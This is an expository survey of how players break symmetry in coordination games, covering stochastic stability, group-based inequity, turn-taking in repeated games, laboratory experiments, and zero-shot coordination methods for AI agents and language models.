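The adjusted prediction fits very well, but it assumes that A and B voters unite behind whichever of their candidates leads the poll, and the adjusted game has a second stable equilibrium that doesn't fit at all. The adjustment also implies more risk aversion than experiments usually find, and Kuzmics and Rodenburger prefer to interpret it as an extra concern for coordinating. It doesn't look like a fixed trait, because people seem to have moved towards the unadjusted equilibrium as they gained experience. When Kuzmics and Rodenburger fitted the value of the middle prize to the poll data alone, they got 1.09 for the first 12 rounds and 0.93, almost its face value, for the last 12.

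The poll also shows how much the symmetry had hurt these voters. Candidate C won 42 of 48 elections without a poll, but only 16 of 48 with one. A chance lead for A or B in the poll gave the eight voters a public reason to unite behind one candidate.

### Rare mistakes and the long run

A game often has several evolutionarily stable equilibria. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and hunting hare are stable, and a population that starts near either one stays there. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, narrow the set by assuming that people in a finite population never stop making mistakes. Occasionally, enough people err at once to push the population from one equilibrium to another. An equilibrium is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become very rare. Peyton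 Young published a related model the same year.

We can find them by counting the mistakes needed to move the population from one equilibrium to the other. In the stag hunt from earlier, hunting stag is worthwhile only if at least three-quarters of the others do too. Among 100 hunters who all hunt stag, about 25 simultaneous mistakes make hare the better choice for everyone. If all 100 hunt hare, it takes about 75 to make stag the better choice. If each hunter errs with a small probability ε, the chances of these two events are roughly proportional to ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵. As ε shrinks, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium.

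Stochastic stability describes behavior in the long run, which may be too far off to matter. If hunters err 1% of the time, the chance that 25 out of 100 err in the same period is about 1 in 10²⁷. A population of this size that starts out hunting stag will keep doing so for any realistic length of time, so its history predicts its behavior better than stochastic stability does. Stochastic stability is more useful when groups are small or mistakes are frequent.

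If two equilibria are mirror images, we can't choose between them by counting the mistakes needed to overturn each one. Suppose two populations play the allocation game, and by convention population 1 takes High. The easiest way to overturn this convention is for just over a third of population 1 to choose Low by mistake, which makes High the better choice for population 2. The reverse convention is equally fragile, so both are stochastically stable and each prevails half the time in the long run. The long-run average is therefore symmetric, even though one population has the better role at almost any given moment.

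The same happens in a single population that plays the colour game with shared colour names. The population moves from red to yellow if 5/11 of its members choose yellow by mistake, while moving back takes mistakes by 6/11. It therefore spends almost all its time matching on yellow, blue or green, divided equally among them. Unlike two strangers, a population with enough time can settle on yellow by accident and keep it as a convention.

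### Social categories and unequal shares

Human populations contain visible groups, and people can treat members of other groups differently from their own. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that this explains much of the inequality between social categories such as gender and race. O'Connor (2025) explained in a lecture that, in a model with one group, the fair outcome has a special status because it is symmetric. When people have visible tags, a rule such as "blues get more and oranges get less" can coordinate them just as efficiently.

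The allocation game shows why such a rule might spread. Suppose half of everyone's meetings are with the other group, and blues take High in those meetings. Within each group, people still play the mixed equilibrium.

| | No visible groups | Blue | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation game | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Dividing 10 units | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Both groups do better than they would in a population without tags, though blues gain much more. An orange who refuses to choose Low gets nothing when meeting a blue, so no individual can improve the arrangement alone.

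The table's second row uses a bargaining game from Cochran and O'Connor's *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (2019). Two people divide 10 units by each demanding 4, 5 or 6. They get what they demand if the total is at most 10, and nothing otherwise. In a single group, everyone demanding 5 is stable and wastes nothing. The group could also end up with two-thirds demanding 4 and one-third demanding 6, but each person would then average only 4. Between two groups, there are three stable conventions: both demand 5, or either group demands 6 and the other 4. The table assumes that blues demand 6 from oranges and that people divide equally within their own group. An orange who demands 5 from a blue gets 0 instead of 4.

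In the allocation game, somebody has to take the lesser role, and the tags raise even the disadvantaged group's payoff. In the bargaining game, by contrast, an equal division was available and just as efficient, so the tags only move units from one group to the other. A society that comes to rely on a category because it helps assign roles may also use it to divide resources, where it brings no overall benefit.

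Cochran and O'Connor extend the bargaining game by making people first agree on how much work each will do. In one stable result, members of one group do less work and take more of the product, for a total payoff of 12 against the other group's 8. In most of their models, inequitable conventions were more likely to emerge than equitable ones, even though the groups were identical and nobody was prejudiced. They present these models as deliberately simple, so the results show how little it takes to produce inequity, but not how any actual inequity arose. Neither group has more power in the models, whereas a review of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that gender roles in most societies also bring unequal access to power, which helps unfair conventions persist.

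## Repeated games: using history to tell players apart

Blues and oranges can take different roles because they see a difference before they play. Two people with no such difference can create one by playing more than once. Suppose both players toss a coin to choose between High and Low until their choices differ, and then keep the roles they have. Eventually, one chooses High and the other Low, and from then on both know who chose High, so their strategy can assign that person a different task. They still use the same strategy, because each would have done what the other did if the coins had landed the other way.

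### Precedents in pure coordination

Kuzmics and colleagues credit Crawford and Haller with the first proper study of what symmetry implies in repeated games. Crawford and Haller consider players with identical preferences, who can use history to coordinate. Suppose both roles in the allocation game are worth 1 and the players meet twice. If they toss coins in the first round, they take different roles half the time. When they do, they can repeat their choices in the second round, and when they collide, they can toss again. This raises their chance of success in the second round from 1/2 to 3/4, so each expects a total of 1.25 instead of 1. Crawford and Haller show that optimal play of this kind can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating, whatever has happened before.

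But two players who took different roles in the first round could also succeed by swapping them, and Crawford and Haller allow either convention. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, objects that the players then face a new coordination problem, because they must choose the same convention. If one repeats and the other swaps, a success in the first round guarantees a collision in the second, and each player's expected payoff is only 0.75. If each picks one of the two conventions at random, the expected payoff is 1, the same as if they had ignored the first round. (Bhaskar prints 1.5 for players who share a convention, but the payoffs give 1.25.) Goyal and Janssen made a similar criticism in 1996.

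The objection is weaker when there are three options. Suppose two players want to choose the same one of three unlabelled objects, and each sees afterwards which one the other chose. They match in the first round with probability 1/3 and can then stay with that object. If they miss, exactly one object remains that neither chose, and both can choose it next. They always match in the second round, so their expected number of matches over the two rounds is 4/3, compared with 5/4 if there were only two objects. No other convention is equally good, because only one object stands out after each history.

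### Talking before playing

Players can also create a history by talking. In a model that Joseph Farrell published in 1987, players go through rounds of simultaneously announcing "High" or "Low" before playing a game like the allocation game once. The first time their announcements differ, each player takes the role they announced. If the announcements never differ, they play the mixed equilibrium.

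Write v for what the players expect if their announcements coincide, and q for the probability of announcing High. A player is indifferent between the announcements when

qv + 2(1 − q) = q + (1 − q)v

With one round of talk, v is 2/3, so q is 0.8 and each player's expected payoff is 0.93. The players take different roles 62% of the time, compared with 44% without talk. A second round raises this to 66.4%. More rounds bring the figure closer to two-thirds but never above it, because each player holds out for High. Farrell showed that, in general, no number of rounds makes coordination certain.

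In Chicken, this kind of talk doesn't help. The driver who has to swerve gets less than in the mixed equilibrium, so neither driver wants to be the only one to announce that they will swerve. Bhaskar cites a 1992 paper by Karl Wärneryd in which players with many possible messages coordinate almost perfectly. But for any rule that assigns roles based on pairs of messages, there is another that reverses the roles and gives the same payoffs, so the players again have to agree on a convention.

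### Keeping roles or taking turns

In the repeated allocation game, the players can compensate whoever takes the lesser role first. Suppose the game has no fixed end, and a payoff one round later is worth 0.9 times as much. This discount factor, δ, can also represent a 90% chance that the game continues after each round. To compare the results with a single play, we can express payoffs as averages per round, so that getting 1 in every round is worth 1.

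Each player chooses High with probability q until their choices differ. Let a be the average payoff, from that round on, of the player who chose High, and b that of the player who chose Low. If the choices coincide, both get 0 and face the same situation one round later. The value v of the game to each player must therefore satisfy two equations, one for each action:

High: v = qδv + (1 − q)a

Low: v = qb + (1 − q)δv

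If the players keep their roles forever, a = 2 and b = 1. Eliminating v gives 9q² − 6q − 2 = 0, so q is about 0.91 and v is about 0.99. Both players hold out for the better role, so they take about six rounds on average to choose differently.

If they take turns instead, the player who chose High first gets 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, while the other gets 1, 2, 1, 2. Their averages are

a = (2 + δ)/(1 + δ) ≈ 1.53 and b = (1 + 2δ)/(1 + δ) ≈ 1.47

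The players now gain little by holding out. Each chooses High with probability 0.55. They take about two rounds to choose different actions and expect a payoff of about 1.36 each.

Under either convention, the players earn 3 between them in every round once their choices have differed. The conventions differ only in how soon that happens. If p = 2q(1 − q) is the chance of choosing differently in a round,

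v = 1.5p/[1 − δ(1 − p)]

This is largest at q = 1/2, where it is 1.364, so taking turns achieves almost all that a symmetric strategy can.

| Discount factor | Keep roles: probability of High | Keep roles: expected payoff | Take turns: probability of High | Take turns: expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.48 |

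Players who keep their roles gain little from being more patient. Each lost round matters less to them, so they hold out longer, and at δ = 0.99 they take about 51 rounds to choose different actions. Their payoff approaches 1, the value of the lesser role. This is because a player whose opponent almost always chooses High can get that role immediately by conceding, and in equilibrium holding out is worth no more.

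Once the players have different roles, they can sustain either convention without threats, because play in each round is then a pure equilibrium of the allocation game. *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2003) studies turn-taking after independent randomisation in a wider class of games, where the outcomes with the highest joint payoff may not be equilibria of a single round. In those games, a player may gain in the short run by breaking the sequence, so players must value future turns enough to keep to it.

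### Why the best symmetric equilibria are egalitarian

Bhaskar uses this difference in incentives to choose between the conventions. He calls keeping roles the bourgeois convention and equalising payoffs the egalitarian one. The simplest case is two rounds of the allocation game without discounting:

| What players do after choosing differently | Probability of High in round 1 | Expected total payoff |
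|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and play the mixed equilibrium again | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Keep roles | 0.71 | 1.62 |
| Swap roles | 0.50 | 1.83 |

If the roles are equally good, keeping them and swapping them give the same payoff, so the players have no basis for choosing. Any difference between the roles, however small, makes swapping better. A slight conflict of interest can therefore make coordination easier, provided that the players look for the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff and expect each other to do so.

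Swapping roles is also better in Chicken, even though it makes symmetry breaking slower. Suppose a collision gives both drivers 0, a driver who goes straight alone gets 2 while the other gets 1, and both get 1.5 if both swerve. Over two undiscounted rounds, drivers who will swap roles choose differently in the first round only 17% of the time, compared with 46% for drivers who will keep them. Yet each expects a total of 2.85 instead of 2.30, because they usually both swerve in the first round. The egalitarian convention helps here by weakening the incentive to pursue the favoured role, which players in equilibrium pursue too often for their joint good.

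*Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) states the general result that, among the symmetric equilibria of such games, the efficient ones must be egalitarian. The argument doesn't assume that players care about fairness. Bhaskar's earlier version applies the same reasoning to pollution permits. If governments base permits on past emissions, firms have a reason to pollute more now.

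The best convention depends on the discount factor δ and on whether the number of rounds is fixed. If δ is at most 1/2, the player who gets High first should get Low in every later round, because one round now is worth at least as much as all later rounds together. If the players are more patient and the game has no fixed end, infinitely many sequences equalise the payoffs exactly. With a fixed number of rounds, exact equality is usually impossible, but for almost every discount factor one sequence is best.

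Bhaskar claimed that players could always find this sequence by giving High to whoever was behind. Kuzmics and Rogers (2012) corrected the claim in *A comment on "Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games"*. The rule can fail because it depends only on the current gap, not on how few rounds remain to correct the next one. For example, with δ = 0.9 and five rounds left, the rule gives the first player High, Low, Low, High, Low, and the players' discounted totals end up 0.64 apart. High, High, Low, Low, Low leaves them only 0.30 apart.

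### What symmetry rules out

Kuzmics and colleagues find that requiring players to use symmetric strategies hardly restricts the payoffs they can reach when they are very patient. In a game with n players and n roles, everybody can choose uniformly at random until all their choices differ, which happens with probability n!/nⁿ in each round. After that, they can follow any plan. Very patient players lose almost nothing by waiting, so they can get arbitrarily close to any feasible division of payoffs, including one in which the same player keeps the best role forever.

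Equilibrium is more restrictive. Suppose a plan is nearly efficient but promises a larger share to whoever first gets High. For the plan to be nearly efficient, players must break symmetry quickly relative to their patience. A player can therefore insist on High in every round, lose little from the delay, and collect the larger share. Every player has this incentive, so the plan isn't an equilibrium. Kuzmics and colleagues prove this for equilibria in which players mix the same way in every round until their choices differ, and in which later play depends only on who did what in that round. They conjecture that it holds for all symmetric equilibria.

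In one two-player game, the good role is worth 1 and the lesser role 0. If asymmetric strategies are allowed, patient players can divide the 1 in any way. In every symmetric equilibrium, neither the player who first gets High nor the other can expect more than 3/4, viewed from the start of the game. The players can still agree to split later payoffs 80 to 20, but they then hold out for so long that the larger share loses much of its value. Equilibria of the simpler kind cover a third of the feasible payoff pairs.

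In an earlier draft, Kuzmics and colleagues call this the lack of a folk theorem. Under a folk theorem, roughly, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than they could guarantee alone. This result fails for symmetric equilibria because the players must first compete for the roles, and patience makes them compete for longer.

Symmetry can break faster in games with fewer symmetries. Kuzmics and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the players score only if they choose High, Medium and Low in one cyclic order. If Player 1 chooses High and the others both choose Low, all three become distinguishable, because the other two are in different positions relative to Player 1. In a three-player allocation game, the two who chose Low would still be interchangeable. Under uniform mixing, symmetry in the cyclic game survives a round with probability only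 1/9.

### The order of turns

Strict alternation slightly favours whoever gets High first. At δ = 0.9, that player's average is 0.05 higher. The Thue-Morse sequence nearly removes this advantage. It starts with High and repeatedly adds a copy of itself with the roles reversed:

High, Low, Low, High, Low, High, High, Low, …

As δ approaches 1, always giving High to the player who is behind produces this order. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that it comes closer to equal payoffs than any repeating pattern of a given length, once the players are patient enough. Other sequences equalise payoffs exactly for one value of δ but may do badly at nearby values, so they are a poor choice for players who don't know δ precisely.

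At δ = 0.9, the Thue-Morse order reduces the gap between the averages from 0.05 to 0.0003. But it raises the expected payoff only from 1.361 to just under 1.364, and it is much harder to follow. Kuzmics and colleagues measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states a simple machine needs to carry it out. Taking turns needs three: still mixing, my turn for High, and my turn for Low. No finite number is enough for Thue-Morse. With n players, an efficient strategy needs at least n + 1 states, and they prove that only rotation through all the roles achieves this minimum, unless the payoffs balance in special ways. Rotation therefore seems the more plausible focal point.

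### Experiments with two and three players

Kuzmics and colleagues tested these predictions in 2010 on Caltech undergraduates, 62 in two-player sessions and 117 in three-player sessions. Each student played ten matches, each with new, anonymous partners. A match lasted either 20 rounds or until a roll of two dice ended it, with a 1 in 12 chance after each round. The good role was worth 30 points and the lesser role 10 or 1. Three-player games also had a third role, worth an amount in between.

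Two players could always work out each other's choices from their own payoffs, but three could not. In some three-player sessions, students saw only their own payoff throughout. In others, they also saw everyone's choices after the group's first success.

| | Two players | Three players, own payoff only | Three players, choices shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in rounds after the first success | 93% | 34% | 68% |
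| Groups that took turns perfectly from then on | 81% | 3% | 30% |
| Groups that were taking turns at the end | 89% | 5% | 52% |

In one two-player session, 74% of pairs alternated perfectly even though the screen showed the difference between the players' total scores, which should have encouraged them to give High to whoever was behind. Groups of three had to choose among several orders. Those that rotated through all three roles always moved from lower to higher payoffs, but the buttons were also arranged from lower to higher payoffs, so the students may just have moved from left to right. When the roles paid 30, 20 and 10, successful groups almost always used a simpler scheme in which two players swapped 30 and 10 while the third kept 20.

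The choices before the first success also suggest that people expected to take turns. In the session with payoffs of 30 and 1, players in equilibrium would choose High 99.7% of the time if they expected to keep their roles, 97% of the time in a single round, and 62.5% of the time if they expected to alternate. The students chose it 48.6% of the time, which is much closer to the prediction for alternating than to the other two, but still clearly below it.

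The exact mixing probabilities fit less well overall. Statistical tests rejected them in 12 of the 13 sessions, though most of the differences were small. In 20-round matches, theory also predicts that mixing varies with the number of rounds left, but the students showed no sign of this. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for turn-taking between two people, but much weaker evidence that people calculate the equilibrium that goes with it.

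### Why people miss the best strategy

Turn-taking is familiar, but other uses of history require more reasoning. Blume and Gneezy (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, studied players who had to choose the same option without shared labels for the options. When the game had three options and was played twice, many players used the optimal strategy. With nine options, most did not, although the optimal strategy was unique.

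A disk with nine equal sectors, two of them marked, shows the difficulty. The other seven sectors form two arcs between the marks, one with an odd number of sectors and one with an even number. The middle sector of the odd arc is therefore unique, and players can find it however someone turns or flips the disk, but nobody chose it in the 2000 experiment.

People may not have noticed this sector, or they may have noticed it but doubted that their partner would. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, separated these explanations. They used a disk with five sectors, two black and three white, and turned and flipped it at random between choices. Some people had to match a partner. Others had to match their own earlier choice, so they didn't need to worry about what anybody else had noticed. Choosing the unique white sector could guarantee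 a match, while choosing a black one gave at best an even chance.

| Position of the black sectors | Chose the unique sector when playing with themselves | Chose it when playing with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Separated by one white sector | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Next to each other | 8 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

Many people missed the unique sector even when they were their own partner, so part of the problem is reasoning. Doubt about the partner seems to matter too, since the numbers in the last column are lower. With 30 people in each group, neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the first becomes highly significant when Blume and Gneezy add 80 people from a similar treatment.

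Such doubt can be justified. If everyone who misses the unique sector chooses black, choosing the unique sector is better only if more than a third of people choose it. Practice also changed behaviour, even without feedback. In the separated version, 24 of 30 people chose the unique sector with a partner after first acting as their own partner.

### When history cannot help

Players who meet only once have no history to tell them apart. Neither does a pair in the last round of a fixed series if both made the same choice in every earlier round. In the allocation game, players in either situation are left with the mixed equilibrium and its payoff of 2/3.

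Repetition doesn't help if players get no feedback. Kuzmics and colleagues give the example of players who learn nothing about their results until all the rounds are over. Their choices may differ in the first round, but neither player finds out, so they can't use the difference to assign roles. Each round's expected payoff depends only on how likely each player is to choose High in that round. In a symmetric equilibrium, that probability must be 2/3 in every round.

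The method also fails if players change partners after every round, unless a new partner can see what a player did before. Players might still try to use their own past choices, for example by each repeating their last one. If five people in a group of ten last chose High and five last chose Low, two people drawn at random have different last choices with probability 5/9. This is slightly better than the 1/2 they would get by tossing coins, but the advantage shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

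## Training agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination is the machine-learning term for getting artificial agents with no shared history to cooperate the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in new traffic situations every day. The firms can agree on a training method, but each trains its own cars separately. Most of this research concerns team games, where the agents only have to reach the same equilibrium.

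### Self-play and the lever game

An agent's policy is its strategy for a game that may last many steps. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the expected total payoff when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. The usual training method, self-play, improves both policies together:

maximise J(π₁, π₂)

In a team game with several good equilibria, separate training runs may settle on different ones. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs.

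Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they get 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1, but chance determines which one in each training run. Agents from separate runs therefore match one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but they never learn to do this in self-play because they can get 1 with their own training partner.

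### Other-play

Other-play changes the objective. It relabels the partner's policy with a random symmetry φ of the game and averages over all the symmetries:

maximise E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Suppose both agents pull the tenth lever with probability r. The random relabelling spreads the rest of the probability evenly over the other nine levers, so the objective is

0.9r² + (1 − r)²/9

The expected payoff is 0.11 at r = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at r = 1, so agents from separate runs all learn to pull the tenth lever. Players in the colour game should name red for the same reason.

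Hu and colleagues prove that the other-play objective equals the payoff when each player independently uses the average of all relabelled versions of their policy. That average treats interchangeable actions alike, so other-play searches for the best profile that respects the game's symmetries. In a team game, this profile is also an equilibrium. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends the objective to games where players' payoffs differ. In its simulations, the objective stops conformists from all settling on the same opinion before they have any evidence.

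The first large test was Hanabi, a card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and they give each other hints about colour or rank as they try to play the cards in order. Hu and colleagues' basic self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where agents are paired with separately trained ones. Other-play, which uses the symmetries between colours, raised the cross-play average to 15.32, and a version with an extra training task reached 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. This self-play agent, unlike the basic ones, had scored 20.99 in cross-play, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee success with people.

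Agents can still develop private conventions when colours are relabelled. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so relabelling them doesn't change it.

### When other-play has several solutions

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can also fail because of ties. In their example, two agents choose between two levers twice. A match scores 1, a mismatch scores −1, and each agent sees the other's first choice. Bhaskar's objection to precedents applies because agents who match in the first round can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

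Both policies have an expected total of 1/2, so other-play may learn either one. But if an agent that repeats meets an agent that switches, their expected total is −1/2.

To say exactly what the agents don't share, Treutlein and colleagues define a label-free coordination game, whose players are the agents' designers:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the same team problem, with the players, actions, states and observations renamed at random.
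2. Each designer runs a learning algorithm on their own copy, which produces a policy for every player.
3. The policies go back into the original names. Each designer supplies one player, and all the designers get the resulting payoff.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that does best when every designer uses it. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the highest achievable payoff equals the best value of the other-play objective when the symmetries also include exchanges of players. Without shared labels, therefore, no common algorithm can beat the best profile that respects these symmetries. They also show that if all the designers use an optimal algorithm, none can gain by switching to another.

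To reach that payoff, the designers also need a tie-breaking rule. Treutlein and colleagues use a neural network with fixed random weights, which assigns a number to each course of play without using its labels. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest average number. This brought cross-play close to the optimum, but Treutlein and colleagues consider it unsatisfactory because designers who share a random network have still agreed on an arbitrary convention. They would rather allow only general principles, such as repeating what worked.

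With ten equally good levers, the agents don't need such a principle. After a match, they have no way to agree on one of the nine unused levers, so repeating is the only optimal choice. Harsanyi and Selten's theory doesn't select repeating if one treats each round's choices as separate actions, because the levers can then be relabelled differently in each round. The agents can no longer recognise the lever that worked, and their expected total falls from −0.7 to −1.6.

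### Learned symmetries

Other-play requires a designer to list the game's symmetries, and the list may be too short to rule out every private convention. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider class of symmetries. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns policies that are optimal in self-play into other such policies. The definition uses policies that occasionally try every action, so that rarely reached situations count too. Every ordinary symmetry of the rules belongs to this class. So does a swap of two actions that lead the game along different paths to the same total payoff, even though the swap is not a symmetry of the rules.

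The agents learn these symmetries from play. Each designer trains several self-play policies, searches for relabellings that preserve their scores, and uses the best ones in other-play. Muglich and colleagues compared three populations of five agents in Hanabi:

| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
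| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

A second test, in the cooking game Overcooked V2, is less convincing. The cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them narrowed mostly because the agents got worse at playing with the partners they trained with. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

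### Randomness during training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, train agents with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. They prove that, under idealised training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The method doesn't require finding those symmetries. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

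In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the self-play score (24.51 and 24.48) but raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, above the previous record of 24.30. Muglich and colleagues' self-play agents used the same basic algorithm and scored only 4.02 in cross-play, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

The bonus can keep agents from learning a good action that depends on a reliable partner. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can give up 8 points to show it to Bob, who then earns 10 points for both of them by naming it correctly. This yields a net 2 points, while quitting yields 1. With a large bonus, Bob answers so randomly that showing him the animal earns less on average than quitting, so Alice learns to quit.

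A similar failure occurs in the lever game. Training with an entropy bonus of size α leads to the probabilities in the logit formula, with λ = 1/α. When agents choose almost at random, each of the first nine levers has an expected payoff of about 0.1, compared with 0.09 for the tenth. When the bonus is large enough to guarantee a single solution, the tenth lever is never the most probable choice, and the cross-play score is again 0.11. High entropy does much better than other-play in Hanabi but fails in the lever game, which other-play was designed to solve.

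### Agents that form conventions as they play

In some games, respecting the symmetries leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) use the example of two agents who must pick the same card from five interchangeable ones. They let each agent see where its partner is attending and train both to attend to the same object. This gave the highest cross-play scores in all three test games. Part of the gain comes from the extra communication channel, which plain other-play lacks.

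Language models have since overtaken these methods in several games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had models write policies as computer programs. In each run, a model had up to two hours to test and revise its program. It could test the program only against itself, but was told to make it work well with independently written partners. The table shows cross-play scores in two Overcooked V2 kitchens and in the card game Yokai.

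| Method | Kitchen with a recipe only one agent sees | Kitchen that requires a new convention during play | Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 47 | −3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 191 | 155 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 196 | 172 | 7.0 |

Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. Memorised solutions probably don't explain this, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. But the models had learned from much of the same text, and Chirra and colleagues accept that this may have helped.

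### Whether to forbid conventions

This possibility leads to the main objection to label-free training. Real partners often share a language, a culture, training data or even code, and a method that forbids conventions discards this information. Chirra and colleagues showed how much this can hurt performance in Hanabi by pairing agents with bots trained on human games, and with a bot that follows conventions published by a community of Hanabi players. Off-belief learning, one of the methods in the table, limits what agents may infer from their partner's past actions.

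| Training method | Cross-play with the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot with published conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of a GPT-6 Astra program and self-play | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

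High-entropy agents play almost perfectly with each other and very badly with the bot that follows human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measure what such agents miss. They calculate each played card's chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. People failed 26.2 percentage points less often than calculated, compared with 21.7 points for the off-belief agents that rely most on conventions and 1.6 for those that rely on them least. The biggest difference between people and agents came from hints about one card that point to another, which people used far more successfully than any of the agents. These people had learned a published system of conventions, though, so the result may not apply to strangers.

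A convention helps only if the partner shares it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the cat and dog game in which Alice can guarantee 5 by showing Bob the animal, or signal for free with a light. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. A correct guess pays 10 and a wrong one −10, so signalling is better than the guaranteed 5 only if the partner understands it with probability above 3/4. When the prompts included a shared set of general principles for coordination, the models consistently chose the guaranteed 5.

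Designers who use label-free training can also add conventions they know the partner shares to the frame, so that actions the conventions distinguish are no longer interchangeable. Similarly, the hybrid in the table trains a neural network in self-play while rewarding it for agreeing with a program that follows the published conventions. It plays well with the convention bot and loses little when paired with its own kind. Designers can treat shared code the same way. An agent that knows its partner reasons exactly as it does can predict the partner from itself, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) distinguishes such agents from those other-play is meant for, which can't rely on this.

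The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much unfamiliar partners share, and experiments can measure this. One test would give each coding agent a version of the same game with independently chosen labels. If their cross-play scores fell sharply, shared labels would explain much of their success. Hayler and colleagues found that calling the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, changed some models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same.

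The other test is to have agents play directly with people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which supplied the bots trained on human games, acknowledges that validating those bots will require such play. The players should include some people who have never learned a published system of conventions. If agents that use everyday cues do better with these newcomers than label-free agents do, the objection is right about ordinary strangers. If the advantage appears only with people who learned the same conventions as the agents, designers should use conventions only when they have evidence that the partner knows them.
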